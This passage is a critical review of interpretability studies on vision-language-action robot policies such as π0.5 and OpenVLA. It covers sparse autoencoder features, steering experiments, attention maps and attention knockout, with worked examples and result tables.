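| Study | Probe capacity or chance | Scene or time step | Information in the input |
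|---|---|---|---|
| Dwivedi and colleagues | Networks with random weights | New rooms for testing | Sensors replaced with noise or blank images |
| Lu and colleagues | None | Removal of near-constant labels | Probes on the initial embeddings |
| Molinari and colleagues | 100 label shuffles per probe | None | Probes on image embeddings |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Shuffled labels at several probe sizes | Swapped nouns, unseen tasks | Probes on raw observations and on PaliGemma |
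| Jeong and colleagues | Comparison with nonlinear probes | None | None |

None of the four VLA studies compared frames from the same time step across episodes, although time is the most obvious confound in robot data. LIBERO-Goal would suit this comparison because its ten tasks share one scene. An experimenter could take the tenth frame of every episode, when the arm has barely moved, and train a probe to predict the gripper's position 50 frames later. With the time step fixed and the image nearly constant, accurate predictions would have to depend on the instruction. Shuffling the gripper positions among episodes of the same task would then show whether the probe had learned anything more specific than which task was being performed.

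## What do sparse autoencoders find in robot policies?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features from a model's hidden states without labels, so unlike a probe, it can find structure that no experimenter thought to label. The hard part comes afterwards, when researchers have to name each feature based on what it responds to and show that the name is right.

### How an SAE separates mixed properties

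A single number in a hidden state rarely corresponds to just one property, such as whether the gripper is closed. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than a layer has coordinates by giving each property its own direction. These directions have to share coordinates, but they interfere little as long as only a few of the properties are present at once.

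In an invented example, a hidden state has two numbers and the policy tracks three properties. "Gripper closing" has the direction (1, 0), "can above the basket" has (−0.6, 0.8) and "drawer open" has (−0.6, −0.8). We can't tell from a first coordinate of −1.2 alone whether the can is above the basket or the drawer is open.

An SAE learns a dictionary of such directions. Its encoder scores every feature and keeps only a few, and its decoder adds up the directions of those it kept. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, use the TopK version:

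$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, \tilde x)\big), \qquad \hat{\tilde x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z .$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the hidden state $x$ after subtracting a learned offset and the mean of its entries and dividing by its length. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the others to zero, and the ReLU removes any negative score that is left. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions, each of length 1, and $z$ holds the strength of each feature. Undoing the normalisation turns $\hat{\tilde x}$ into the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training minimises

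$$\mathcal L = \frac{\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2}{C} + \frac{1}{32}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde e - \hat e_{\text{aux}} \rVert^2}{C},$$

where $C$ is a constant that sets the scale. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is there for "dead" features, which have not been active for 500 training steps. It trains them to reconstruct the remaining error $\tilde e = \tilde x - \hat{\tilde x}$, so that some of them become useful again.

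The table shows the results of applying an SAE with the three directions above, $k = 1$ and no normalisation. Its encoder takes the dot product of the hidden state with each direction.

| Properties present | Hidden state | Scores | Code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing, strength 3 | (3, 0) | 3, −1.8, −1.8 | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Can above basket, strength 2 | (−1.2, 1.6) | −1.2, 2, −0.56 | (0, 2, 0) | (−1.2, 1.6) |
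| Drawer open, strength 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) | −1.2, −0.56, 2 | (0, 0, 2) | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| Can above basket, strength 2, and drawer open, strength 1 | (−1.8, 0.8) | −1.8, 1.72, 0.44 | (0, 1.72, 0) | (−1.03, 1.38) |

The SAE distinguishes the second and third rows even though they share a first coordinate. In the last row, it misses the open drawer and leaves a squared error of 0.92. With $k = 2$, it would find both properties, but at strengths of 1.72 and 0.44 instead of 2 and 1, because the two directions overlap.

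SAEs are trained to reconstruct each hidden state from a few directions, and nothing in the loss refers to meaning. Swann and colleagues say on their project page that each direction has to be checked individually to see whether it matches a single human concept. They preferred SAEs to principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variation, because the components they obtained from it did not correspond to tasks or stages of an episode.

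### Memorised scenes and general movements

Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on layers 0, 5, 11 and 17 of both the backbone and the action expert of π0.5. They used two versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on LIBERO and one on DROID, a varied collection of real-robot recordings. For OpenVLA, they trained SAEs on layers 0, 8, 16, 24 and 31. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens, so each SAE received one vector per time step.

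Their dictionaries are small, with one feature per coordinate for π0.5 and one for every two coordinates for OpenVLA, because larger ones left many features dead. SAEs were originally used to give separate directions to more properties than there are coordinates, which a dictionary this small cannot do. It may still find directions that are easier to interpret than the coordinates.

The researchers drew 20 features from each of six dictionaries and counted a feature as interpretable if its activity consistently lined up with an identifiable movement event or visual state. Of the 120 features, 95 qualified. Layer 5 of the LIBERO-trained backbone had the most (18 of 20), while layer 11 of the DROID-trained backbone and layer 24 of OpenVLA had the fewest (14 of 20 each). Samples of 20 are too small to rank the layers, since the 95% intervals are about 70 to 97% for 18 of 20 and 48 to 85% for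 14 of 20. The researchers also chose each description after looking at the feature's activity and did not inspect raw coordinates or random directions in the same way, so it is unclear how often a person would find a pattern in an arbitrary direction.

An interpretable feature can be very narrow, such as one that responds only to a single kitchen scene. Swann and colleagues call such features memorised. General features respond to the same kind of event across many episodes. To sort thousands of features, Swann and colleagues computed four statistics for each.

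- Episode coverage $c$ is the share of episodes in which the feature is active at least once.
- Mean onset count $\bar o$ is how often it switches on in an episode, averaged over the episodes where it is active. It switches on when its strength passes 0.1 and off when its strength returns to zero.
- Mean activation magnitude $\bar a$ is its average peak strength in those episodes.
- Relative run length $\bar\ell$ is the average length of an active stretch, as a share of the episode.

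They then labelled 15 general and 15 memorised features by hand for each dataset and fitted a logistic regression. For LIBERO it gives

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,\bar o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,\bar a - 0.36\,\bar\ell), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} .$$

| Policy and training data | Layer | Active features | General | Memorised | Memorised, all layers studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
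| π0.5, LIBERO | Backbone 5 | 2,044 | 32 | 98.4% | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | Backbone 5 | 2,046 | 104 | 94.9% | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 8 | 1,775 | 8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |

(The last column covers only backbone layers for π0.5. The OpenVLA row is hard to interpret, because the paper lists a checkpoint fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial but analyses episodes from LIBERO-Goal.)

These percentages depend heavily on the classifier's formula. One LIBERO feature is active only at the start of an episode, when the arm is in its home position. It appears in 73% of episodes regardless of scene and task, and the researchers regard it as general. But its statistics ($\bar o = 1$, $c = 0.732$, $\bar a = 0.037$, $\bar\ell = 0.127$) give a probability of 0.27, so the classifier labels it memorised. Even a feature that switched on exactly once in every LIBERO episode would need an average peak strength of at least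 0.98 to be classified as general.

A feature for an object or goal would tend to switch on once and stay on, because the object usually stays in view and the instruction doesn't change during an episode. In LIBERO, the feature would also be active only in the few tasks that involve that object or goal, so the classifier would almost certainly label it memorised. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the policy represents objects and goals.

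The comparison between LIBERO and DROID has a similar weakness. Each dataset has its own formula, so some of the gap between 98.4% and 94.9% may come from the change of formula. The home-position feature, for example, would score 0.64 under the DROID formula and be classified as general. Separate formulas are defensible because DROID episodes are longer and more varied.

The classifiers' accuracy is weak evidence that they are reliable. When the researchers held out one labelled feature at a time and predicted its label from the others, the LIBERO classifier got all 30 right and the DROID classifier got 29 right. But the researchers had excluded ambiguous features, and they had used the activity statistics, which are the classifiers' inputs, to help assign the labels. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since reused the approach, combining the four statistics with three others to compare VLAs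 with world-action models.

Comparing models within DROID avoids the change of formula. The features' median probability of being general fell from 0.190 after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning to about 0.18 after 30,000 to 90,000. It was 0.206 for a version trained with knowledge insulation, which protects the backbone from changes caused by training the action expert. The direction of these differences supports the idea that fine-tuning on narrow data encourages memorisation, but Swann and colleagues call them subtle.

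### Hovering over the bowl

Swann and colleagues describe in detail four general features that follow the stages of picking up and placing an object. In layer 5 of the LIBERO-trained backbone, one is active when the hand is above an object it is about to grasp, and grows stronger as the object moves to the centre of the wrist camera's view. Another is active while the robot carries an object, and grows stronger as the hand nears the destination. A third follows grasping and placing, and the fourth follows the approach to the final destination. All four appear in more than 99% of episodes, whatever the object.

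To steer with a feature, the researchers added a multiple of its decoder direction to the hidden state at every token, from the tenth time step to the end of the episode. Steering with the pre-grasp feature made the robot approach the target and hover above it without picking it up, in all three tasks tested. Steering with the transport feature made it skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, also in three tasks. In one of these, the empty hand ran into the basket and pushed it aside.

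These results suggest that the features help determine which stage of the task the policy carries out. The same direction sent the hand to a plate in two tasks and to a basket in the third, so the destination must have come from somewhere in the policy other than these features.

The evidence is also selective. Swann and colleagues report that many features with a clear pattern of activity had weak or unpredictable effects when steered. They present the successful cases as example rollouts, with no closed-loop comparison against random directions, and they did all the steering in simulation.

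### Starting from the robot's movements

Jin and colleagues search for features whose activity changes when the robot's movement changes, which avoids labelling features manually. First, an algorithm reduces the path of the robot's hand to the fewest waypoints that, when joined by straight lines, reproduce it within a fixed error. The researchers then group each task's waypoints into events, using the camera images, the robot's state and the elapsed time, and keep events that occur in at least half of the rollouts. Finally, they score every feature by how closely its activity around an event matches a spike, a step up or a step down.

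Their SAEs process individual tokens and use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest scores across a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active features than others. Before testing features, the researchers replaced the policies' hidden states with SAE reconstructions to check whether these preserved what the policies needed. π0.5 still succeeded in at least 95% of rollouts at every layer tested. OpenVLA did best at layer 31, with 34.8% success compared with 68.0% normally. At layer 16, it failed every time even though the SAE captured 99.9% of the variance, so a reconstruction can be almost perfect by the usual measure and still lose something the robot depends on. OpenVLA outputs movements as bins, so a tiny error can select the wrong bin, and these errors build up over a rollout.

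For the main test, Jin and colleagues therefore left the unreconstructed part of the hidden state in place. To suppress feature $i$, with strength $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, they subtracted only its own contribution:

$$h' = h - z_i d_i .$$

They suppressed one feature at a time and compared the event-based ranking with rankings by average activity and with randomly chosen features. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the top three or five features of each ranking.

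| Part of the policy | No edit | Ranked by change at events | Ranked by activity near events | Ranked by activity throughout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.7 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 73.0 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 89.3 |

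Ranking features by their response to task events clearly helps in OpenVLA. In π0.5's backbone, no single feature mattered much. In its action expert, suppressing almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail, so ranking by events had no advantage over ranking by average activity. Suppressing a strongly active feature also removes more of the hidden state than suppressing a weakly active one, which may explain part of the difference between ranked and random features. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, suppressing features chosen for one task's events harmed other tasks nearly as much, which suggests that the tasks share features for movement.

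A success rate can miss changes in how the robot moves. In two bowl-placing tasks, the researchers scaled a few action-expert features up and down. In each task, amplifying one feature by a factor of 1.5 made the robot lift the bowl 6 to 7 cm higher, but all 50 trials succeeded. One of those features came from the rankings and the other from the random sample.

The study also tests a real robot told to approach either red or yellow poker-style chips. Suppressing selected features at layer 17 of the action expert left the hand farther from the named chips. The features therefore affect the approach, but the researchers could not reliably control which colour the robot approached. They also acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear, since their descriptions apply to the events.

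### Names that hold on new episodes

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, fixed their list of possible names before looking at any feature. The list includes states, such as "the bowl is grasped", and decisions, such as "the gripper closes next". For the set of tokens $F$ at which a feature is active and the set $X$ at which a concept is true, they compute

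$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap X|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap X|}{|X|} .$$

A feature can be named after a concept if its precision for that concept is at least 0.9, its recall is at least 0.05, and it has been active at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall becomes the name. The name must then pass the same test on new episodes, with at least five episodes contributing to the feature's activity and none supplying more than half of it.

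The researchers trained their SAEs on individual tokens, with four times as many features as coordinates and a penalty on the total strength of the active features instead of TopK. They applied the same naming rule to raw coordinates and random directions. The table shows how many concepts had a name that held on new episodes. For LingBot-VLA, another policy with an action expert, the ranges cover two SAEs and both signs of the raw coordinates.

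| Units | π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | π0.5 backbone on a real robot, stove task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 42–53 | 37–39 | 16–23 | 14 |
| Raw coordinates | 13–16 | 22–29 | 12–14 | 0 |
| Random directions | 8–11 | 14 | 12 | 0 |

In OpenVLA, names given to SAE features still applied on a task left out of the fitting. No names still applied for raw coordinates, random directions, or features of an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the policy. This is the best evidence so far that SAE features reflect something the policy learned, because neither a person's imagination nor the naming rule can explain the difference.

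SAEs have a smaller advantage over raw coordinates for upcoming movements in LingBot-VLA. In one of the two SAEs for the bell task, 11 decisions had a named feature, but just as many had a named raw coordinate. In π0.5's action expert on the real robot, at the first denoising step, four concepts in each task had a named raw coordinate and none had a named SAE feature. Linear probes still decoded the robot concepts almost perfectly, so the lack of a named feature is poor evidence that the information is missing.

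The recall threshold of 0.05 is also low, so a feature named "bowl grasped" may be inactive in 95% of the moments when the robot holds the bowl and respond only to one kind of grasp.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether the decision features affect movement by fixing one at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 directions. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while random directions and other features had almost no effect. In π0.5, the arm moved along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. Fixing the feature for "forward along x" reduced the share of forward steps from 36% to 6%.

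Probes trained on labelled movements gave directions with the same reversal, so the SAE was not the cause. Flow matching offers a possible explanation, though the study does not test it. For a half-finished movement $x_t$, the direction that the action expert has to predict is

$$x_1 - x_0 = \frac{x_1 - x_t}{1-t} .$$

If the feature tracks how far $x_t$ already points forward, strengthening it would signal to the later layers that less forward motion is needed. The reversal resembles the one Jeong and colleagues found with their static probe for mug height. In both cases, the name accurately described what was represented but was misleading about how changing it would affect the robot's behavior.

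A monitor uses the same named features to warn of failures. For each feature, it records whether the feature is active, what fraction of the recent past it has been active, and how often it has switched on or off. The table compares this monitor's AUROC with that of one given the full hidden states.

| Policy and tasks | Named features | Full hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial / Object / Goal | 1.00 / 0.89 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.91 / 0.92 |
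| π0.5, four LIBERO tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| LingBot-VLA, pot / bell | 0.58 / 0.72 | 0.60 / 0.63 |
| π0.5 on a real robot, stove / cups | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.74 / 0.61 |

The two monitors perform about equally well, and on the real robot neither is clearly better than chance. In simulation, the π0.5 monitor with named features raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes, compared with 6% for the other monitor, and usually reacted sooner after the failure began.

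Named features are attractive mainly because they might explain why a policy failed. A language model turns their activity into a short diagnosis, for example that the policy decided to close the gripper but never represented the bowl as grasped. These diagnoses mostly match the record of active features, but they gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. A simple rule applied to the same record got 16. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to a list of concepts that does not cover the stages needed to tell the failures apart.

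### One direction or several

The position of a hand varies continuously in three dimensions, and a single direction can only become stronger or weaker. An SAE therefore tends to divide such a quantity among several features, each covering part of its range, without recording that they belong together. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces single directions with blocks. With $b$ numbers per block, the reconstruction is

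$$\hat x = \sum_g z_g D_g ,$$

where $z_g$ is a row of $b$ numbers and $D_g$ contains $b$ directions. The encoder keeps the $k$ blocks with the greatest length $\lVert z_g \rVert$. The length indicates how strongly the feature is present, and the position within the block indicates which variant it is. With $b = 1$ the method reduces to a TopK SAE, so the two can be compared on equal terms.

The researchers trained both kinds on 52 million individual token states from 45,344 episodes. One block in π0.5 tracks the hand's position, although the policy receives joint angles rather than coordinates. A block in MolmoAct2, another policy, groups the two sides of the gripper, which an SAE assigns to separate features.

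In MolmoAct2, the best single block also predicted the robot's state and progress better than the best single SAE feature, and removing a block changed the predicted movement more than removing a feature did. Both comparisons favour blocks, because a block of three numbers can hold more information than one number, and removing it takes more away. The researchers matched the total number of active coordinates, but that doesn't remove the advantage, since the scores compare single blocks with single features.

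A fairer test is whether editing features can redirect the robot. The researchers placed two objects at opposite ends of a table, named one in the instruction, and searched automatically for a small set of features that, when edited, would send the hand to the other. They then edited the same features in new episodes. "Recovery" below is the effect of editing these features as a share of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state.

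| Place of the edit | SAE features needed | SAE recovery | Three-number blocks needed | Block recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object noun, layer 3 | 3.5 | 81.9% | 2.2 | 83.8% |
| Image tokens, layer 7 | 36.3 | 97.3% | 20.4 | 84.6% |
| Token that produces the action, layer 23 | 1.0 | 98.2% | 1.0 | 99.7% |

Blocks need fewer features than the SAE but more numbers. At the image tokens, they need about 61 numbers to the SAE's 36, and the SAE transfers better. Blocks have a clearer advantage in complete rollouts. When the researchers edited the noun throughout 60 trials, blocks redirected the robot to the other object every time, and it finished the task in 93.3% of trials. SAE features redirected it in 88.3% of trials, and it finished the task in 75.0%.

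One experiment in the paper uses a block to choose training data. The block, in π0.5, is active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers fine-tuned the policy again without learning from the 1.38% of training tokens where this block was strongly active. When they forced the gripper shut before a grasp, the new policy took 12.9 seconds on average to reopen it, compared with 3.1 for ordinary fine-tuning (these figures are from the paper's table; its text gives 14.3 and 1.9). Normal performance did not suffer. Removing random moments had little effect, so the data selected using the block had taught the policy to recover.

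### Objects and goals, or phases of movement?

Most of the named features concern movement. Swann and colleagues highlight eight general features, four from LIBERO and four from DROID, all of which correspond to stages or types of grasping and placing. Jin and colleagues derive their events from the hand's path, so these events cannot reveal a change of target that leaves the path unchanged.

Ahmed and colleagues' list is broader. It has 42 to 53 concepts for each π0.5 task in LIBERO, of which 15 to 17 are decisions about movement and 26 to 36 are states, including the phase of the task, contact with objects and the object visible in an image patch. The feature for the basket, for example, was right 92% of the time, compared with 9% for a guess based on the patch's position.

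No concept on the list describes which object the instruction names. The experiment could not have tested such a concept for π0.5, because it used a single task per suite. In OpenVLA, the image patches come before the instruction, so object features at those patches can describe only the scene.

SAEs and blocks trained on individual tokens provide evidence of object features that go beyond a single image patch. In the DROID-trained π0.5, Swann and colleagues found one feature that responds to nouns in the instruction but not to the images, and another that responds to lids and pots in both the instruction and the images. The second appears only in a narrow set of episodes, and they found such features harder to interpret overall. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* describes a block in π0.5 that responds to containers in the camera images and to words for them. A feature that responds to both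 words and images could help a policy match a word to an object, but these responses do not establish that the policy uses it for that.

The edits to the noun show more directly that the policy uses goal information. But they are made early in the network, where changing the features of "apple" to those of "banana" is close to changing the word itself. *Editing the Goal* (2026) tested such edits at different layers of π0.5. At layer 0, swapping SAE features at the goal word made the robot carry out the other task in 20 of 20 rollouts. At layer 5 the swap worked only partly, with at most 4 successes in 20 on LIBERO-Object, and at layer 11 it did not work. Replacing the word's entire hidden state at layer 5 still redirected the robot in 10 of 10 rollouts in both LIBERO-Spatial scenes, so the SAE features there seem to miss some of the goal information. By layer 11, that information may already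 have spread to other tokens.

The individual features were not very specific either. In 39 of 40 tests that removed a single feature at layer 0, the policy's success rate on the original task stayed at 80% or more. Most of the 40 tests removed features chosen for their link to the goal word. With one type of SAE on LIBERO-Object, swapping the features selected for the word worked about as well as swapping random ones. A successful swap can therefore show that the policy uses information in the word's hidden state without showing that any one feature represents the goal.

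## Where does a robot policy's attention fall, and does blocking it matter?

An attention map covers a single moment, so one map that is bright on the right object is limited evidence that the policy has found its target. Scores computed over many maps are better evidence, and blocking some of the attention shows whether the robot needs it.

### From weights to a map

Every token has separate attention weights in every head of every layer, too many to show in one picture. An action-to-image map uses the action tokens' weights to show which patches directly supply information for the movement. An instruction-to-image map uses the weights of a word such as "bottle" to show which patches supply information to that word's hidden state. A policy could match "bottle" to the right patches while its action tokens attend to something else.

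Researchers also have to choose layers and heads, or average over them. *DTP* (2026) computes a heatmap at each layer for every action token and combines the heatmaps into one to find and remove patches that draw attention away from the task. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single head. Averaging can hide a head that tracks the target when many others don't, and a single head chosen for its good map may be unlike the rest.

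An attention map also doesn't show how much weight the image gets overall. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *VLA-Trace* that π0.5's action tokens gave about 19% of their weight to the wrist camera and 9% to the main camera. Groups of tokens gave 28 to 45% to BOS, a marker at the start of the text that has no meaning of its own. A map over the main camera's image would show only how the 9% is divided.

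### Scoring maps against the scene

Shi and colleagues scored action-to-image maps on LIBERO-Long. At each step they averaged the weights over the action tokens, which gives a value $\bar A_j$ for each patch $j$. The simulator supplies a mask $M$, the set of patches that show a given object or part of the robot. With $H$ as the tenth of patches with the highest values, the scores are

$$\text{Mass} = \frac{\sum_{j \in M} \bar A_j}{\sum_j \bar A_j}, \qquad \text{IoU}_{90} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|}, \qquad \text{Hit} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the highest } \bar A_j \text{ is in } M \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

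Attention mass is the share of the image's attention that falls inside the mask. IoU₉₀ measures the overlap between the mask and the tenth of the patches with the most attention. The peak-hit rate, which is the average of Hit, measures how often the patch with the most attention lies inside the mask.

In an invented image of 20 patches, three show a can and have attention weights of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. Two show the gripper, with weights of 0.09 and 0.04, and the other 15 have 0.01 each. The weights add up to 0.40, and the brightest tenth consists of the patches with 0.09 and 0.05. If the mask covers only the can, the mass is 0.30, the overlap is 1/4 and the peak falls outside the mask. Adding the gripper to the mask raises the mass to 0.63 and the overlap to 2/5, and the peak then falls inside it.

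The same thing happens in the real scores, which cover full rollouts.

| Mask | OpenVLA: mass | Overlap | Peak hit | π0.5: mass | Overlap | Peak hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and task objects | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Task objects only | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Gripper only | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Rest of the arm | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

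OpenVLA's peak-hit rate of 0.96 looks like near-perfect grounding, but its brightest patch is usually on the robot. On the task objects alone, π0.5 has the higher rate. (OpenVLA's three separate rates add up to 1.19, so some patches count for more than one region.)

An overlap of about 0.15 with the objects is better than it sounds. The brightest tenth of a 256-patch image contains 26 patches, so an object covering six patches can score at most 6/26, or 0.23. Patches chosen at random would score about 0.02 for that object. But the mask sizes aren't reported, so it is hard to say how far the actual scores exceed chance.

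Most LIBERO-Long tasks have two parts, so Shi and colleagues also scored the first and second halves of each rollout separately. When the task was to turn on the stove and put a moka pot on it, attention moved from the stove to the pot. They conclude that the policies encode the order of the subtasks. A simpler possible explanation is that attention follows the gripper's surroundings, since the gripper also moves from the stove to the pot.

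### Maps that grow diffuse after fine-tuning

In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) used attention maps to study what robot training does to a vision-language model. They showed each model a scene, asked whether it could see a named object, and mapped the attention in its middle layers. The maps from Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, were sharp and centred on the object, while those from a fine-tuned OpenVLA were diffuse and often highlighted the background or other objects.

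This evidence consists of pictures, with no score for how diffuse the maps are. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of robot training, because OpenVLA was built on a different vision-language model, Prismatic.

Kachaev and colleagues separately compared OpenVLA with Prismatic using their test suite, VL-Think. In it, a robot has to put a carrot on the board that shows a named colour, shape or sign, while a vision-language model only has to report whether the board is there and where. OpenVLA scored 0.24 on public information signs and 0.32 on weather symbols, while Prismatic scored 0.62 on both. Both models scored 0.69 on colours. The robot's task was designed to be physically easy, but part of the gap may still come from the difference between moving a carrot and answering a question.

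A linear classifier on OpenVLA's visual features showed a milder decline, with accuracy on ImageNet-100 falling from 79.9% before task-specific fine-tuning to 77.5% afterwards. Adding a training loss that kept the middle layers' patch states close to the features of a frozen vision model raised accuracy to 82.1%, sharpened the attention maps, and improved the robot's performance in 12 of 13 unfamiliar conditions. The extra loss changed the hidden states directly, so the sharper attention may have been a by-product of the improvement rather than its cause.

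Shi and colleagues' pictures seem to show the opposite. In their examples, fine-tuning moved attention from the background towards the robot and the objects. However, they plotted the attention from action tokens, and compared VLAs before and after training on the test tasks. Fine-tuning could easily sharpen the attention used for a familiar movement while weakening the model's ability to find an arbitrary object by name.

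### A head that follows the target

Park and colleagues looked for attention heads in π0.5 that show which object the robot is approaching. They recorded every head during four episodes, one from each task in a LIBERO-Spatial variant with obstacles. For each head, they measured the average attention mass on the target while the arm reached for it and on the destination while the arm placed the object. Only a few heads scored highly. The best was head 3 in layer 12, which they used unchanged on all four suites.

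Software for running large models usually doesn't store attention weights, to save time and memory. Park and colleagues therefore save the hidden states that enter the layer and recompute the weights for one head, using only the queries of the action tokens and the keys of the main camera's patches. This takes 0.8 milliseconds. The softmax covers only those patches, so their weights always add up to one. The resulting map shows how the head's attention is distributed across the image, but not how much attention the image gets relative to other tokens.

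The system identifies the target by adding up the attention weight on each object over several recent frames and dividing by the object's visible area, so that a large object isn't favored just for covering more patches. The object with the most attention per unit of area counts as the target if it leads clearly. A safety filter then treats everything else as an obstacle and adjusts the arm's movements to avoid it. If no object leads clearly, the filter treats the whole scene as an obstacle.

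With moving obstacles, the attention-based filter reduced the collision rate by an average of 44 percentage points compared with a filter that fixes one obstacle's position at the start. Much of that gain must come from tracking the objects, since the other filter never updates the position. Static obstacles test the attention signal more fairly, because in that case the simulator gives the other filter the correct obstacle. Averaged over the four suites and two obstacle placements, the robot completed the task without a collision in 57% of episodes with the attention-based filter and 59% with the other filter. The attention-based filter did clearly worse on some long tasks, and in one setting its rate was 24.0%, compared with 42.5% for the other filter.

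The head's map is therefore a useful measure of where the arm is going and can help predict whether an episode will succeed. But Park and colleagues changed the robot's commands and left the attention alone, so they did not test whether π0.5 needs this head to find its target.

### Blocking attention

Attention knockout is a more direct test. Before the softmax, the experimenter adds $-\infty$ to the score $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$ for chosen pairs of tokens, which makes the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ zero.

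Knocking out attention to one token also raises the weights on the others, because the softmax rescales those that remain. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) notes this for the same method in vision-language models. In the earlier tomato-sauce example, blocking the patch that shows the sauce raises the milk's weight to 0.731 and the weight of the word "tomato" to 0.269, and the head's output changes from (2.84, 1.16) to (0.54, 3.46). Knockout can therefore give later layers inputs unlike anything in training.

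Shi and colleagues applied knockout to all layers of π0.5 and OpenVLA. The table shows success rates in per cent, from 200 episodes per suite in each condition.

| Blocked attention | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **π0.5:** none | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| Actions to images | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Actions to all text tokens | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| Actions to the instruction only | 86.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
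| Actions to BOS and newline only | 57.5 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Between images and text | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Between images and text, and actions to all text tokens | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| **OpenVLA:** none | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| Actions to images | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| Actions to all text tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Actions to newline only | 53.5 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 71.5 |
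| Text to images | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

π0.5 almost always fails when its action tokens cannot attend to the images. Blocking their attention to text hardly matters on three suites, but cuts success on LIBERO-Long from 93.5% to 39.0%. It would be natural to conclude that long tasks need more language. Yet blocking only the words of the instruction leaves success at 86.0%, while blocking only BOS and the newline marker reduces it to 57.5%. Most of the loss thus seems to come from two tokens that don't name any object or action. Their hidden states could contain information from the rest of the input, but removing BOS also forces the action tokens to redistribute a lot of weight.

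On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 needs the instruction, yet it still succeeds in 96.5% of episodes when its action tokens cannot attend to any text. The instruction must have reached them through the image tokens, which can attend to text in this model. When Shi and colleagues instead blocked attention between image and text tokens, success fell to 11.5%.

With both routes blocked, nothing from the instruction can reach the action tokens. π0.5 still completed 71.5% of episodes on LIBERO-Long but only 10.5% on LIBERO-Goal, about the rate expected from guessing among ten tasks. Jiang and colleagues found similar rates when they replaced the instruction with a random sentence, so two very different interventions indicate that π0.5 can often do without language on LIBERO-Long but not on LIBERO-Goal.

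On LIBERO-Long, blocking only the attention between images and text reduces success to zero, but also blocking the actions' attention to text restores it to 71.5%. Missing information cannot explain the first failure, because the second block removes even more information and success rises. More likely, text states computed without the image disrupt the action tokens. A drop in success after blocking attention can therefore come from distorted information as well as lost information.

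By the time OpenVLA produces an action, its text tokens have already gathered visual information. This may be why it still succeeds in 44.0% of LIBERO-Spatial episodes when its action tokens cannot attend to the image. When they cannot attend to the text, it always fails, even on LIBERO-Object, where the task can be inferred from the scene. Losing the goal therefore cannot fully explain the failures. Blocking attention to the text also removes access to the fixed wording around the instruction and to the visual information stored in the text tokens.

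Shi and colleagues also blocked attention in single layers and in groups of neighbouring layers. On LIBERO-Long, π0.5 was most vulnerable near the layer where its action tokens attend most to the images, and blocking attention to images there reduced success to 4%. OpenVLA had several vulnerable regions spread over more layers.

They describe knockout as a test of whether information is necessary under one specific intervention. It doesn't show that the blocked information would be enough to produce the behaviour, and they warn against equating the failures it causes with those caused by unfamiliar scenes.

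### When the two routes disagree

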